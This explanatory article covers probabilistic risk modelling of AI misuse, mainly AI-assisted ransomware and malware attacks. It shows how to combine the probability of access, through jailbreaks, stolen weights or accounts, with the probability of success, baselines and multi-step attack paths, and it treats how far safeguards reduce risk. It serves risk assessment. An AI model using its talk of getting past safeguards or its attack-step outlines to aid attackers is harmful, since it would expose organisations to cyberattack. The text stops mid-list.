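# Splitting the probability of AI misuse into access and success given access

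## What is split, and the equation that joins the parts

An assessment of AI misuse risk estimates how likely people are to cause serious harm with the help of an AI model, and how large that harm would be. The harms studied are mostly cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Several governments now expect developers of the most advanced models to make such assessments, but have largely left the method open. The EU AI Act's Code of Practice, for example, calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

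Much of the evidence in these assessments concerns capability. A tester runs the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and records which ones it completes. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, because a benchmark score doesn't measure how probable or severe any harm would be. Harm also depends on who can use the capability and whether their attack succeeds. A model that can write working malware may still add nothing to crime if its developer keeps every criminal out, and it may add little even if criminals can use it freely, because writing the malware was never what held them back.

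Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found something close to that last case in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They put 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot to leading models of the time. The models complied with most requests, but their answers were only moderately accurate, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this kind of use to be moderate. They also discuss phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up a password or opening a file. Language models had proved good at writing such messages, yet reports of phishing to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Writing the email may not have been what limited phishing. This evidence is old and concerns models far weaker than today's, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that criminals may have been slow to take up the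 tools, but it still illustrates how a model can score high on a test without a matching rise in actual harm.

### The split and its scenario

The remedy is to estimate access and success separately. An actor has access if it can use the model's dangerous capabilities. It might gain access by circumventing safeguards, altering an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), stealing a closed model's parameters, or using an account the developer has approved. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training, filters and account bans, that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks.

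*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits the probability that a cybercrime group develops and deploys malware into p(success | access to capabilities) and p(access to capabilities), where the vertical bar means "given". A group has access if it has either jailbroken the model (got it to ignore its safeguards) or obtained its weights (the model's parameters). It may then use the model in any way it likes, including as a chatbot or inside a larger set of tools. Murray and colleagues asked their panel of cybersecurity experts only about success given access, so the paper gives no figure for access itself.

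Malware is one component of a longer scenario. A cybercrime group sends carefully targeted fraudulent messages, a technique called spear phishing, to get into the systems of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. It installs malware there, gains administrator rights, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario has six parts:

1. the number of groups that would carry out this kind of attack;
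2. the number of attempts each group makes in a year;
3. the probability that the spear phishing gets the group in;
4. the probability that the group develops malware and deploys it successfully;
5. the probability that the group then achieves its objectives;
6. the economic damage from an attack that succeeds.

Groups, attempts and dollars of damage are quantities. Spear phishing, malware and achievement of objectives are the steps of the attack path, in that order. Each step has a probability that applies only to groups that have completed the earlier steps.

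### The probability rules behind it

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose 200 groups try the attack, 80 of them get in by spear phishing, and 20 of those 80 deploy working malware. The probability of success with malware, given successful phishing, counts only the 80 groups that got in, so it is 20 out of 80, or 0.25. The probability of completing both steps counts all 200 groups, so it is 20 out of 200, or 0.10.

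The chain rule connects these numbers. The probability that two events both happen equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the one:

P(phishing and malware) = P(phishing) · P(malware | phishing) = 0.40 · 0.25 = 0.10

A longer path works the same way, with one more factor for each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the probability of completing the whole attack as the product of the stage probabilities, each conditional on success at all the earlier stages. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each factor is conditioned in this way.

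The law of total probability covers outcomes that can come about in more than one way. It applies to a set of cases that do not overlap and together include every possibility. The probability of the outcome is the sum, over all the cases, of the probability of each case times the probability of the outcome given that case. Access and no access are two such cases, since a group either has access to the model's dangerous capabilities when it reaches the malware step or does not.

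### The full equation for one step

Write *a* for the probability that the group has access, *p1* for its probability of success if it has access, and *p0* for its baseline, the probability that the same group would succeed without the model's help. A group can succeed with access, which by the chain rule has probability a · p1. It can also succeed without access. The probability of no access is 1 − a, so this second case contributes (1 − a) · p0. The law of total probability adds the two:

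**P(success) = a · p1 + (1 − a) · p0**

The result is a weighted average of p1 and p0. If nobody has access it equals the baseline, if everybody does it equals p1, and otherwise it lies between them. Uplift is the increase over the baseline, so subtracting p0 from both sides gives its size:

**Uplift = a · p1 + (1 − a) · p0 − p0 = a · (p1 − p0)**

For a worked case, take a = 0.30, p1 = 0.60 and p0 = 0.25. The baseline is the one that Murray and colleagues gave their experts for the malware step, and 0.60 lies within the experts' range of 40–65% for a model that has mastered the whole of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The access figure is invented for the arithmetic. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 groups that have all reached the malware step:

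| | Groups | Successes | Successes if the model did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access | 300 | 180 | 75 |
| Without access | 700 | 175 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 355 | 250 |

The probability of success is 0.18 + 0.175 = 0.355. The uplift is 0.30 · (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.105, which corresponds to the gap of 105 between the two totals. If the probabilities of the other steps don't change, raising the malware step from 0.25 to 0.355 makes completion of the whole attack path 1.42 times as likely, whatever those probabilities are.

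Multiplying the two factors of the split gives a · p1 = 0.18, the probability that a group both gets access and succeeds. This omits the 175 groups that succeed without access, so it is not the overall probability of success. Reading it that way would imply that giving criminals a capable assistant reduces their chance of success, because 0.18 is lower than the 0.25 they would have had with no model at all. With these values of p1 and p0, the same error arises whenever a is below p0/p1, about 0.42.

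The bare product understates the total, and it is also a poor measure of what the model adds. Of the 180 groups that succeed with access, 75 would have succeeded without it, so 0.18 overstates the uplift by 0.075.

The error matters most when an assessor wants to know what a safeguard achieves. Suppose a better filter halves access, from 0.30 to 0.15. The bare product also halves, to 0.09, so the filter seems to have removed half the danger. But the full probability falls only from 0.355 to 0.3025, or by about 15%. The uplift, which halves from 0.105 to 0.0525, is the fair measure of the filter because no safeguard on the model can push the probability of success below the 0.25 that the groups manage on their own.

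Using p0 in the no-access term assumes that a group that fails to get access does exactly as well as if the model had never existed. That may be wrong if the group lost weeks on the attempt or turns to another model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define their baseline as an actor that makes little or no use of AI. If a group without access to the new model can use an older one that raises its chance of success to 0.35, then 0.35 belongs in the no-access term, and the new model's own uplift falls to 0.30 · (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.075. An assessor therefore has to say what the baseline includes. A baseline without any AI is also getting harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on unassisted attacks to become scarce as attackers build AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

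The equation also applies to one kind of actor at a time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a scheme for classifying the people who might misuse open-weight models, links technical skill both to getting past safeguards and to benefiting from partial capabilities in ways a less skilled user would not. Skilled groups probably also have a higher p0. If an assessor pools them with novices, the groups without access will be disproportionately less skilled, and their success rate will be lower than the pooled baseline.

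### When the bare product is enough

The product a · p1 is enough when an assessment only needs to count AI-assisted successes. For example, a developer may want to know how many successful attacks will involve its model, perhaps to plan for investigations or estimate legal exposure. The answer here is 180 in 1,000. That count includes the 75 groups that would have succeeded without the help, so it would be wrong to report all 180 as harm that the model caused.

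In the other case, the baseline is near zero because the attack is so difficult that hardly anyone in the relevant group could complete it unaided. If p0 is 0.001, p1 is 0.05 and a is 0.30, the product a × p1 is 0.015 and the full probability is 0.0157. That difference is negligible given the uncertainty in the inputs.

But "near zero" here has to mean small compared with a · p1. If p0 and p1 stay the same and strong safeguards reduce access to 0.01, a · p1 drops to 0.0005, while the no-access term is 0.00099, nearly twice as large. So including the baseline becomes more important as safeguards improve, even for an attack that almost nobody could carry out alone.

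### A coarser split: existence, misuse, harm

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, divide the problem elsewhere. As a simplified example of step-by-step analysis they give:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) · P(capability misused | exists) · P(harm occurs | misused)

The formula of Wisakanto and colleagues also uses the chain rule, with three events. Its first factor, the probability that the capability exists, has no counterpart in the split by access. Murray and colleagues treat capability as a condition, asking how likely success is if the model can solve exercises up to a certain difficulty. Giving the capability its own probability is useful when a model is still in development or when testers suspect they have missed something.

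The misuse factor combines conditions that the SaferAI scenario treats separately. Misuse requires an actor who wants to misuse the capability, tries to, and has access. Suppose an assessor puts P(capability misused | exists) at 0.06. That might be a 60% chance that someone tries and a 10% chance that they get access, or a 10% chance that someone tries and a 60% chance that they get access. In the first case, the safeguards already block most attempts. In the second, they are weak, and the probability is low only because there are few attackers, which the developer does not control and which could change. The harm factor likewise combines the stages of the attack (spear phishing, malware and achievement of objectives) with whether the damage reaches a given level. Like a · p1, the formula counts only harm done with the model's help, so it has no baseline term, and uplift has to be calculated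 separately.

Wisakanto and colleagues do tell assessors to break scenarios down further and to consider dependencies between the steps. Under their framework, assessors also give likelihoods in broad bands, most a factor of ten wide. With bands this wide, merging access with other factors matters less, because a filter that halves access will often leave the estimate in the same band. The coarse formula suits a survey of many different risks, but someone deciding whether a particular safeguard is good enough needs a separate estimate of access.

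### Origins in probabilistic risk assessment

Both approaches descend from probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods for estimating the chance and severity of failures in complex systems. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, and later spread to nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and other industries. Jackson and colleagues identify the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a loss of coolant, and forks at each point where a safety system might work or fail. Analysts assign probabilities at every fork and multiply them along each path.

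The equation for one step is a small event tree that forks at access and again at success. Two of its four branches end with working malware, one with access and one without. The full probability is the sum of those two branches. Multiplying the probability of access by the probability of success given access gives only the branch with access.

The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues defines risk, as is usual in this tradition, as the product of how often the triggering event occurs, the probability that the whole sequence then follows, and how much harm results. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, an earlier framework from cybersecurity, uses a similar set of factors: the frequency of threat events, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss. In the SaferAI scenario, the number of groups and their attempts per year determine the frequency, the three steps of the attack path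 determine the probability of the sequence, and the economic damage is the harm.

The inherited classical methods assume that analysts can specify most failure modes in advance, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. The expression a(p1 − p0) also covers only a single step of a single attempt, so it leaves out other kinds of uplift. In the methodology paper, experts are asked to consider whether AI draws in less skilled actors, lets each group make more attempts, or increases the damage from each success.

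## Defining the actor, the attack path and what counts as access

A probability of success means little until the assessor has said who attacks whom, by what method, with which model and for how long. In the malware pilot, for example, Murray and colleagues asked a panel of experts how likely the cybercrime group was to create malware if a given hacking exercise was the hardest one the model could solve. The experts asked what level of defence to assume, how good the average group is at using language models, how long the group has, and whether the model solves the exercise every time or solved it only once.

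An expert who imagines three months of undisturbed work will give a higher estimate than one who imagines a weekend, even if they agree about everything else, and the average of their estimates doesn't apply to either scenario. On the easiest exercise, one expert first said 75%, while six others said between 25% and 35%. After the group discussion, that expert said 30%. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

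The wording also left the outcome unclear. The scenario step was to develop and deploy malware, but the question mentioned only creating it. Some experts lowered their estimates of the group's chance of success because the victim's security software might catch the malware, which is much more of an obstacle to deploying malware than to writing it.

### What the scenario has to fix

The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues defines a scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Established lists of each gave 560 combinations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the same approach and kept nine. They favoured attacks that had been common and those where they expected AI to help, and dropped unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

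They define the actor using five levels of operational capacity (OC) that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The resources given here for OC1 to OC3 come from the actor profiles in the cyber report.

| Level | Typical actor | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur hacker | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual or very small criminal group | One to three people, about $10,000 |
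| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, well-resourced terrorist organisation, industrial spy or disgruntled employee | About ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group or intelligence agency, in its standard operations | Able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, in its few top-priority operations | Up to about 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

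The levels apply to operations, so a state agency can run an OC3 operation when the target doesn't merit a higher level. Murray and colleagues call an actor OC3 if that is the highest level its operations reach.

A capability level only partly describes an actor. RAND grouped syndicates with disgruntled employees because defending against them takes a similar investment, but the two may use an AI model differently. An employee of the target starts inside the network and may skip the step that a syndicate finds hardest. The level also hardly matters for some attack methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same scale to the theft of AI companies' research methods, and the specialists they consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5.

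A scenario should also state how well the target is defended. Two of the nine scenarios have the same kind of OC3 syndicate carrying out the same kind of ransomware attack, stealing a company's data, encrypting its systems and demanding payment. In one, the victim has annual revenue of $10–50 million and basic security practices. In the other, it has revenue of $250 million to $1 billion and defences one level higher on a standard maturity scale. The syndicate's probability of success has to be estimated separately for each.

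The time frame has to specify when an attempt begins. Murray and colleagues cite a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Spread over 3,000 criminals, that would be about 160,000 attempts each, so the count probably includes every automated scan or fraudulent email. Murray and colleagues instead start counting when a group has chosen a vulnerable system and tries to break in, and they estimate that a ten-person group makes about 200 such attempts a year. The success rates per scan and per attempted break-in differ enormously, though both might appear as "the probability that an attack succeeds".

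The methodology paper answers the pilot's question about model reliability. By its definition, a model "can solve" an exercise if it succeeds more than nine times in ten, also solves the easier exercises and usually fails the harder ones. The assessor should also state which tools the actor can connect to the model.

### ATT&CK tactics as steps

With the scenario fixed, the assessor can list the steps. Murray and colleagues take theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It has 14 tactics, each an objective that an attacker may pursue: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Under each tactic it lists techniques, which are particular methods of reaching the objective. ("Initial access"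 here means entry to the victim's network and has nothing to do with access to the AI model.)

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, which map the possible routes through one particular network. But no single network can represent a whole class of companies, and there could be too many probabilities to estimate. Tactics are general enough to avoid these problems. Attackers may use them in a different order, repeat some and skip others, so the researchers ask for one probability per tactic, covering every time the attacker uses it. They count each tactic as either achieved or not, which leaves partial successes, such as stealing some of the data, out of the model.

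A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would defeat the attack. The ransomware scenario for smaller companies includes 11 of the 14 tactics. It leaves out persistence, which means keeping a foothold through restarts and password changes, because a group that works fast can finish without it. One security firm still saw some form of persistence in 82% of ransomware attacks in 2022. Making it a required step with a probability of 0.8 would lower the estimate for the whole attack by a fifth and exclude the groups that succeed without it.

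Defence evasion is essential, but it is left out as a separate step because the attacker has to do it during almost every other step, and experts already allow for it there. Suppose security software stops half of all attempts to run malicious code, so the execution step has a probability of 0.5. Adding a separate evasion step of 0.5 for the same software would count one obstacle twice and lower the product to 0.25.

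In some scenarios, Murray and colleagues give reconnaissance and resource development a success probability of 1, because an attack that fails at either step never starts. Complete failure at these steps instead lowers the number of attempts per year. But an AI model may also improve the quality of the preparation, and the estimate will omit that gain unless the assessor includes it in the later steps.

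### Three ways of joining sub-steps

Some steps are worth dividing into techniques. If a step is divided into two techniques with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the assessor has to say how they combine.

**AND** applies when the attacker needs both. The chain rule applies, so 0.2 has to be the second technique's probability once the first has worked:

P = p₁ · p₂ = 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12

**OR** applies when either is enough and the attacker can try both. The step fails only if both techniques fail, so if their failures are independent:

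P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.68

**CHOICE** applies when either is enough but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim. The law of total probability gives the formula, with q for the probability that the attacker picks the first technique:

P = q · p₁ + (1 − q) · p₂

If q is 0.5, this comes to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40. (In these three formulas the subscripts number the techniques, so p₁ is not the success given access of the main equation.)

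The same two numbers therefore give 0.12, 0.40 or 0.68. Under CHOICE, a model can also provide uplift without making either technique more likely to work. If its advice leads every attacker to the better technique, q rises to 1 and the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

When two routes share a step, the methodology paper calculates that step once. Suppose both techniques lead to the same final step, which has a probability of 0.5. The probability that at least one technique works is 0.68, so the probability of completing the attack is 0.68 · 0.5 = 0.34. Joining the two complete routes by OR, at 0.30 and 0.10, would give 0.37, which is too high because it counts the final step as two independent chances.

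### How finely to divide

The last step of the pilot's scenario, achieving the objectives, combined lateral movement, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. The later cyber report treats them as separate steps. Narrower steps are easier to think about and can be matched to benchmarks that test the same skills. They also show where attackers get stuck, and so where a defence would help most.

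The drawbacks of a detailed breakdown are less obvious. A specialist asked whether a state agency will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such agencies succeed. If the question covers only two named techniques, the specialist's answer leaves out any others the agency might use. Risk analysts sometimes add a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, so any route they missed lowers the estimate. Experts may also picture different attacks when they judge small steps separately, and multiplying their answers may then give a probability that matches no possible attack. A detailed breakdown also takes more work. The ransomware scenario for smaller companies had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of model capability, so each expert made 50 judgements per round, each with a range and a written reason.

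The methodology paper deals with the trade-off through a few rules:

- Divide a step until an expert can estimate it and it captures each way in which AI might help.
- Leave out steps the attacker can do without.
- Leave out steps whose ways of failing already count in an earlier step.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
- Stop dividing when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than one overall judgement, which is typical where data exist on how often the whole step succeeds.

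The cyber report adds that a step which nearly always succeeds isn't worth dividing, because the extra detail can hardly change the result. These rules reduce the errors, but whether an expert "can estimate" a step is still a judgement, and two careful teams could draw up different paths for the same attack.

### Where access ends and success begins

The experts in the cyber study, like those in the pilot, estimated the probability of success assuming complete access. Murray and colleagues left out the probability of getting that access, and suggest that later work could add it as a separate factor. Anyone who adds it has to define access as strictly as the experts did. Many real attackers will have only partial access, and the assessor has to decide how to classify them.

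Partial answers are the most common case. A safeguarded model may refuse the most dangerous requests but still help with ordinary programming. Suppose that out of 1,000 groups, 200 get unrestricted use and succeed with probability 0.60, 300 get partial answers and succeed with probability 0.35, and 500 get nothing and succeed at the baseline of 0.25. That makes 120 + 105 + 125 = 350 successes, so the true probability of success is 0.35. The assessor will reach the same total whether partial answers count as access or not, as long as all the estimates use the same definition.

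| Treatment of partial answers | Access | Success given access | Success without access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.2875 | 0.350 |
| Access | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.350 |
| Access, but success judged for unrestricted use | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| No access, but success marked down for refusals | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.290 |

The last two rows mix definitions. The third treats the 300 groups as if the model had answered everything. The fourth counts refusals twice, lowering both the access figure and the success figure. The true uplift over the baseline is 0.10, but the mixed versions give 0.175 and 0.04.

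Treating partial answers as no access also raises the probability of success without access to 0.2875, above the unaided baseline, because some of the groups counted as having no access had help. The short formula a · (p1 − p0) would give an uplift of 0.07 and miss the other 0.03, so the assessor has to calculate the total probability of success first and then subtract the baseline.

Which definition is more convenient often depends on the evidence. If volunteers in an experiment used the model with its safeguards on, their success rate already reflects the model's refusals. Multiplying that rate by the probability of getting past the safeguards would count the refusals twice.

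**An account that is later banned** raises the same problem. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 groups open an account and the developer bans half of them before the model has helped them. If access means uninterrupted use, *a* is 0.20 and success given access stays at 0.60. If it means getting an account at all, *a* is 0.40 and success given access falls to 0.425, the average of 0.60 for the groups that keep their accounts and 0.25 for those that are banned. Both definitions give an uplift of 0.07. Combining 0.20 with 0.425 counts the bans twice and halves the uplift to 0.035. A ban may also come too late to matter, or the group may open another account, so we can't tell how many attackers lost access from the share of accounts banned alone.

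**A weaker open model** may or may not count as access, depending on what is being assessed. If the assessment is about one particular new model, a group that has only the weaker one lacks access, and any improvement in its chances from that model belongs in the no-access term. If the assessment is about AI models in general above some level of capability, the group has access provided its model reaches that level, and success given access has to reflect the models such groups actually use. It is a mistake to count everyone with an open model as having access and then use a success rate estimated for the stronger model. The baseline needs checking too. In the cyber report, it assumes that any AI the attackers have can't solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks used, so it doesn't describe attackers with a freely available model that can.

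In the pilot, Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed about **actors who have the model but can't use it well**. One group gave low estimates partly because they considered using a language model effectively a rare skill, so they counted lack of skill as a reason for failure despite access. An assessor could instead treat an actor who can't get useful work out of a model as lacking its capabilities, and lower the access figure. Counting skill under success is usually simpler, because an actor can lack it whether they broke the safeguards or downloaded the weights. Skill in getting past safeguards, however, belongs under access.

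### A question that states the conditions

The example question below covers one step, running malware, in the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Access means unrestricted and uninterrupted use, so the expert should lower the estimate for the group's limited skill with the model but not for refusals or bans. The deadline and the description of the group's skill are illustrative.

> A criminal group of about ten experienced professionals (OC3), with about $1 million and its own attack infrastructure, wants to extort a ransom from a company with 75–250 employees and annual revenue of $10–50 million. The company has basic security practices in place but has added no new defences against AI-assisted attacks. The group has already entered the company's network through a vulnerable web application. While preparing and carrying out the attack, the group has unrestricted use of model M, with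 no refusals, bans or usage limits, and can connect it to ordinary programming tools. M solves exercise T and all easier exercises in the benchmark more than 90% of the time, and usually fails harder ones. The group's members use chatbots daily but have never built their own AI tools, and they use no other AI model. What are your lowest plausible value, highest plausible value and best guess for the probability that, within seven days of entering the network, the group gets its malware running there without the company stopping it? How confident are you that the true value lies within that range? What would your answers be for the same group, company and deadline if the group had no AI model?

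## Why each estimate must be conditional on the earlier steps

An expert who estimates the malware step has to picture a group that is already inside the company's network. Compared with most groups that set out to attack, this one may have more skill or money, may have picked a company with weaker defences, and is more likely to have had help from an AI model. Each of these would also improve its chances at the malware step. The probability used in the multiplication is therefore usually higher than the probability for an average group facing the same task.

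Weak targets are the simplest case. Suppose 20% of companies have poor defences, and each step of an attack succeeds with probability 0.80 against them and 0.20 against the rest. An attack on a randomly chosen company gets through the first step with probability 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Most attacks on well-defended companies fail at this step, so poorly defended companies are the targets of half the attacks that get through, up from 20% at the start. The second step therefore succeeds with probability 0.50, even though the companies and attackers haven't changed. An assessor who enters 0.32 for both steps would put the probability of completing both at 0.10, but the correct figure is 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.16.

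### Three steps with lasting access

Access to a model sorts groups in the same way. Take the earlier figures: 30% of groups have access, and a step succeeds with probability 0.60 with access and 0.25 without, which averages 0.355. Now suppose the attack path has three such steps, and a group that has access at the start keeps it to the end. Out of 100,000 groups:

| | With access | Without access | Total | Share with access | Success rate at this step |
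|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 | 30% | |
| After step 1 | 18,000 | 17,500 | 35,500 | 51% | 0.355 |
| After step 2 | 10,800 | 4,375 | 15,175 | 71% | 0.427 |
| After step 3 | 6,480 | 1,094 | 7,574 | 86% | 0.499 |

The share with access follows from Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an effect given its cause into the probability of the cause given the effect. After one success it gives:

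P(access | one success) = a · p1 / (a · p1 + (1 − a) · p0) = 0.18 / 0.355 = 0.51

After two successes, p1 and p0 enter as squares:

P(access | two successes) = a · p1² / (a · p1² + (1 − a) · p0²) = 0.108 / 0.15175 = 0.71

The whole path succeeds with probability 0.0757. The chain rule gives this as 0.355 · 0.427 · 0.499, but it is quicker to multiply along each branch first and apply the access probability once:

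**P(all three steps) = a · p1³ + (1 − a) · p0³ = 0.0648 + 0.0109 = 0.0757**

If the steps differ in difficulty, the product of the three separate p1 values replaces p1³, and likewise for p0.

Multiplying the average success probabilities for the three steps gives 0.355³ = 0.0447, which is 41% too low, because it treats the groups at each step as a fresh draw from all 100,000. The error in uplift is proportionally larger. Without the model, the groups would complete the path with probability 0.25³ = 0.0156, so the true uplift is 0.060, but multiplying the averages gives 0.029.

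Including the probability of access at every step is a worse mistake. Using a · p1 for all three steps gives 0.18³ = 0.0058. This applies the probability of access twice more to groups that already had the model before the first step, and it leaves out groups that succeed without the model. The result is about a third of the success rate the groups would have if the model didn't exist.

For two steps, the size of the first error has a simple formula. The average of a squared number exceeds the square of its average by the variance, which here is a(1 − a)(p1 − p0)²:

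P(both steps) = 0.355² + 0.30 · 0.70 · 0.35² = 0.126 + 0.026 = 0.152

If every group has the same chance, the variance is zero and multiplying averages introduces no error. The variance grows as the groups' chances become more unequal, and the product falls further below the true probability with each extra step.

The table also shows why the source of an access figure matters. Murray and colleagues note in the cyber report that attackers publish very little, and that what they reveal typically concerns successful attacks. An assessor who took the access figure from such cases would get a number near 86% in this example, but only 30% of the groups that set out had access, and the path should start with that 30%.

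In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues told their experts to assume both that the spear phishing had worked and that the group had access. This makes the task easier, because the experts don't have to work out how much a successful phishing attack raises the odds that the group has a model. In the example, groups with access have a success rate of 0.60 at every step, so once access is assumed, an earlier success is no further evidence of it. The experts still have to allow for skill, resources and the target.

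### Whether access lasts

Some kinds of access last for the whole attack. A group that has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a closed model's weights still has that model at later steps. A universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works for nearly any harmful request, also lasts unless the developer blocks it.

A group has to get access again if the developer closes its account between steps, and may have to if the safeguards vary by subject. A model might help with a persuasive email but refuse anything that resembles malware, so access at the phishing step is weak evidence of access at the malware step.

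If the chance of access is 0.30 at every step, regardless of what happened before, then 0.0447 is the right answer. Even then, 0.0058 would be too low, because it leaves out every group that managed at least one step unaided.

Most cases probably lie between these extremes, because a group that got past the safeguards once is better placed to do it again. An assessor can handle these cases by also estimating the probability that a group with access keeps it until the next step and the probability that a group without access gains it. If 80% keep it each time and no group gains it later, the path succeeds with probability 0.059. If every group lost access after the first step and none got it back, the probability would be 0.022, half the 0.0447 that multiplying the averages gives. Bans that hold can therefore reduce the probability below 0.0447.

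### Skill as a common cause

Access and success given access may also depend on each other within a single step, because the same people tend to be good at both. Suppose 90% of actors are less skilled and 10% are skilled:

| | Share of actors | Access (a) | Success given access (p1) | Access and success (a · p1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Skilled | 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
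| Average over all actors | | 0.105 | 0.14 | 0.0345 |

Counting only AI-assisted successes, the true joint probability is 0.9 · 0.005 + 0.1 · 0.300 = 0.0345. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.105 · 0.14 = 0.0147, less than half the true value. The missing 0.0198 is the covariance of access and skill at using it, a measure of how far the two rise together. An assessor could therefore measure both averages perfectly and still get the wrong joint probability by multiplying them.

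"Success given access" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of actors with access who succeed, which is 33% (0.0345 / 0.105), or the probability that a randomly chosen actor would succeed if given access, which is 14%. The first figure is higher because 57% of those who gain access are skilled, compared with 10% of all actors.

The right figure depends on the question. To estimate AI-assisted successes under the present safeguards, an assessor should multiply the average access probability of 0.105 by 33%. If the developer published the weights and everyone obtained them, the right figure would be 14%, and using 33% would more than double the answer. The same distinction applies to evidence. Known cases of misuse involve people who got access on their own, while an experiment that assigns a model to volunteers at random estimates what happens when people with the volunteers' mix of skill are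 given access.

The same example shows how a safeguard can look more effective than it is. A filter that stops all the less skilled actors and none of the skilled ones cuts average access by 43%, from 0.105 to 0.060, but cuts AI-assisted successes by only 13%, from 0.0345 to 0.0300. An assessor who multiplied the new access figure by an unchanged 33% chance of success given access would wrongly conclude that successes had also fallen by 43%.

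### When earlier steps make later ones harder

Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely to succeed. A group may get into a network but leave traces that alert the defenders. Encrypting a company's files reveals the attack, so a group that encrypts them before copying the data will have a harder time copying it. Early steps also use up time and money. Under a seven-day limit, a group that spent six days gaining administrator rights has one day left for everything else.

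Suppose 40% of the groups that enter a network set off an alarm, which cuts their chance at each later step from 0.50 to 0.10. The next step succeeds with probability 0.6 · 0.50 + 0.4 · 0.10 = 0.34. Of the groups that complete it, 88% set off no alarm, so the step after that succeeds with probability 0.45. The alarms lower the conditional probability at first, but it partly recovers because most of the groups that set them off have failed by then. An expert who is told only that the group "has entered the network" may picture a quiet entry and answer 0.50, so the expert should also be told whether the defenders know about the entry.

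In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues describe how earlier steps can make later ones harder or easier. An attacker who leaks identifying information while getting in may still carry on, but with a lower chance of evading the defences later. Once an attacker has found a way to move between a company's machines, however, they can often use it again, so repeating a tactic may be easier than the first attempt.

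### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and errors of reasoning, thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities by multiplying stages at all. The usual mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, is to list the stages leading to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a small number. He objects that people can do this for almost any outcome, including ones that later happened.

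Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* takes its main example from Nate Silver, an American statistician known for his election forecasts. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these chances gives at most 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, and Silver put the chance of nomination at 2%.

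By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. This gap is better evidence that Silver's 2% was wrong than Trump's win is, since unlikely things happen. Arbital allows that a low figure in advance may have been reasonable. But a candidate who had passed four stages was probably much stronger than Silver had supposed, and Silver should have estimated the last two probabilities for that stronger candidate.

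Silver later wrote that he had made "a big mistake", rather than just been unlucky, because his early forecasts had no statistical model behind them, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses the claim that the starting probability should have been 10–12%. To reach 11% in six equal stages, each stage needs a probability of about 69%. Raising every stage from 50% to 69% makes the product about seven times as large, even though the change to each stage seems modest.

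Arbital traces the fallacy to several habits, and most of them could affect an estimate of an attack:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities, as in the shortcut that gave 0.0447.
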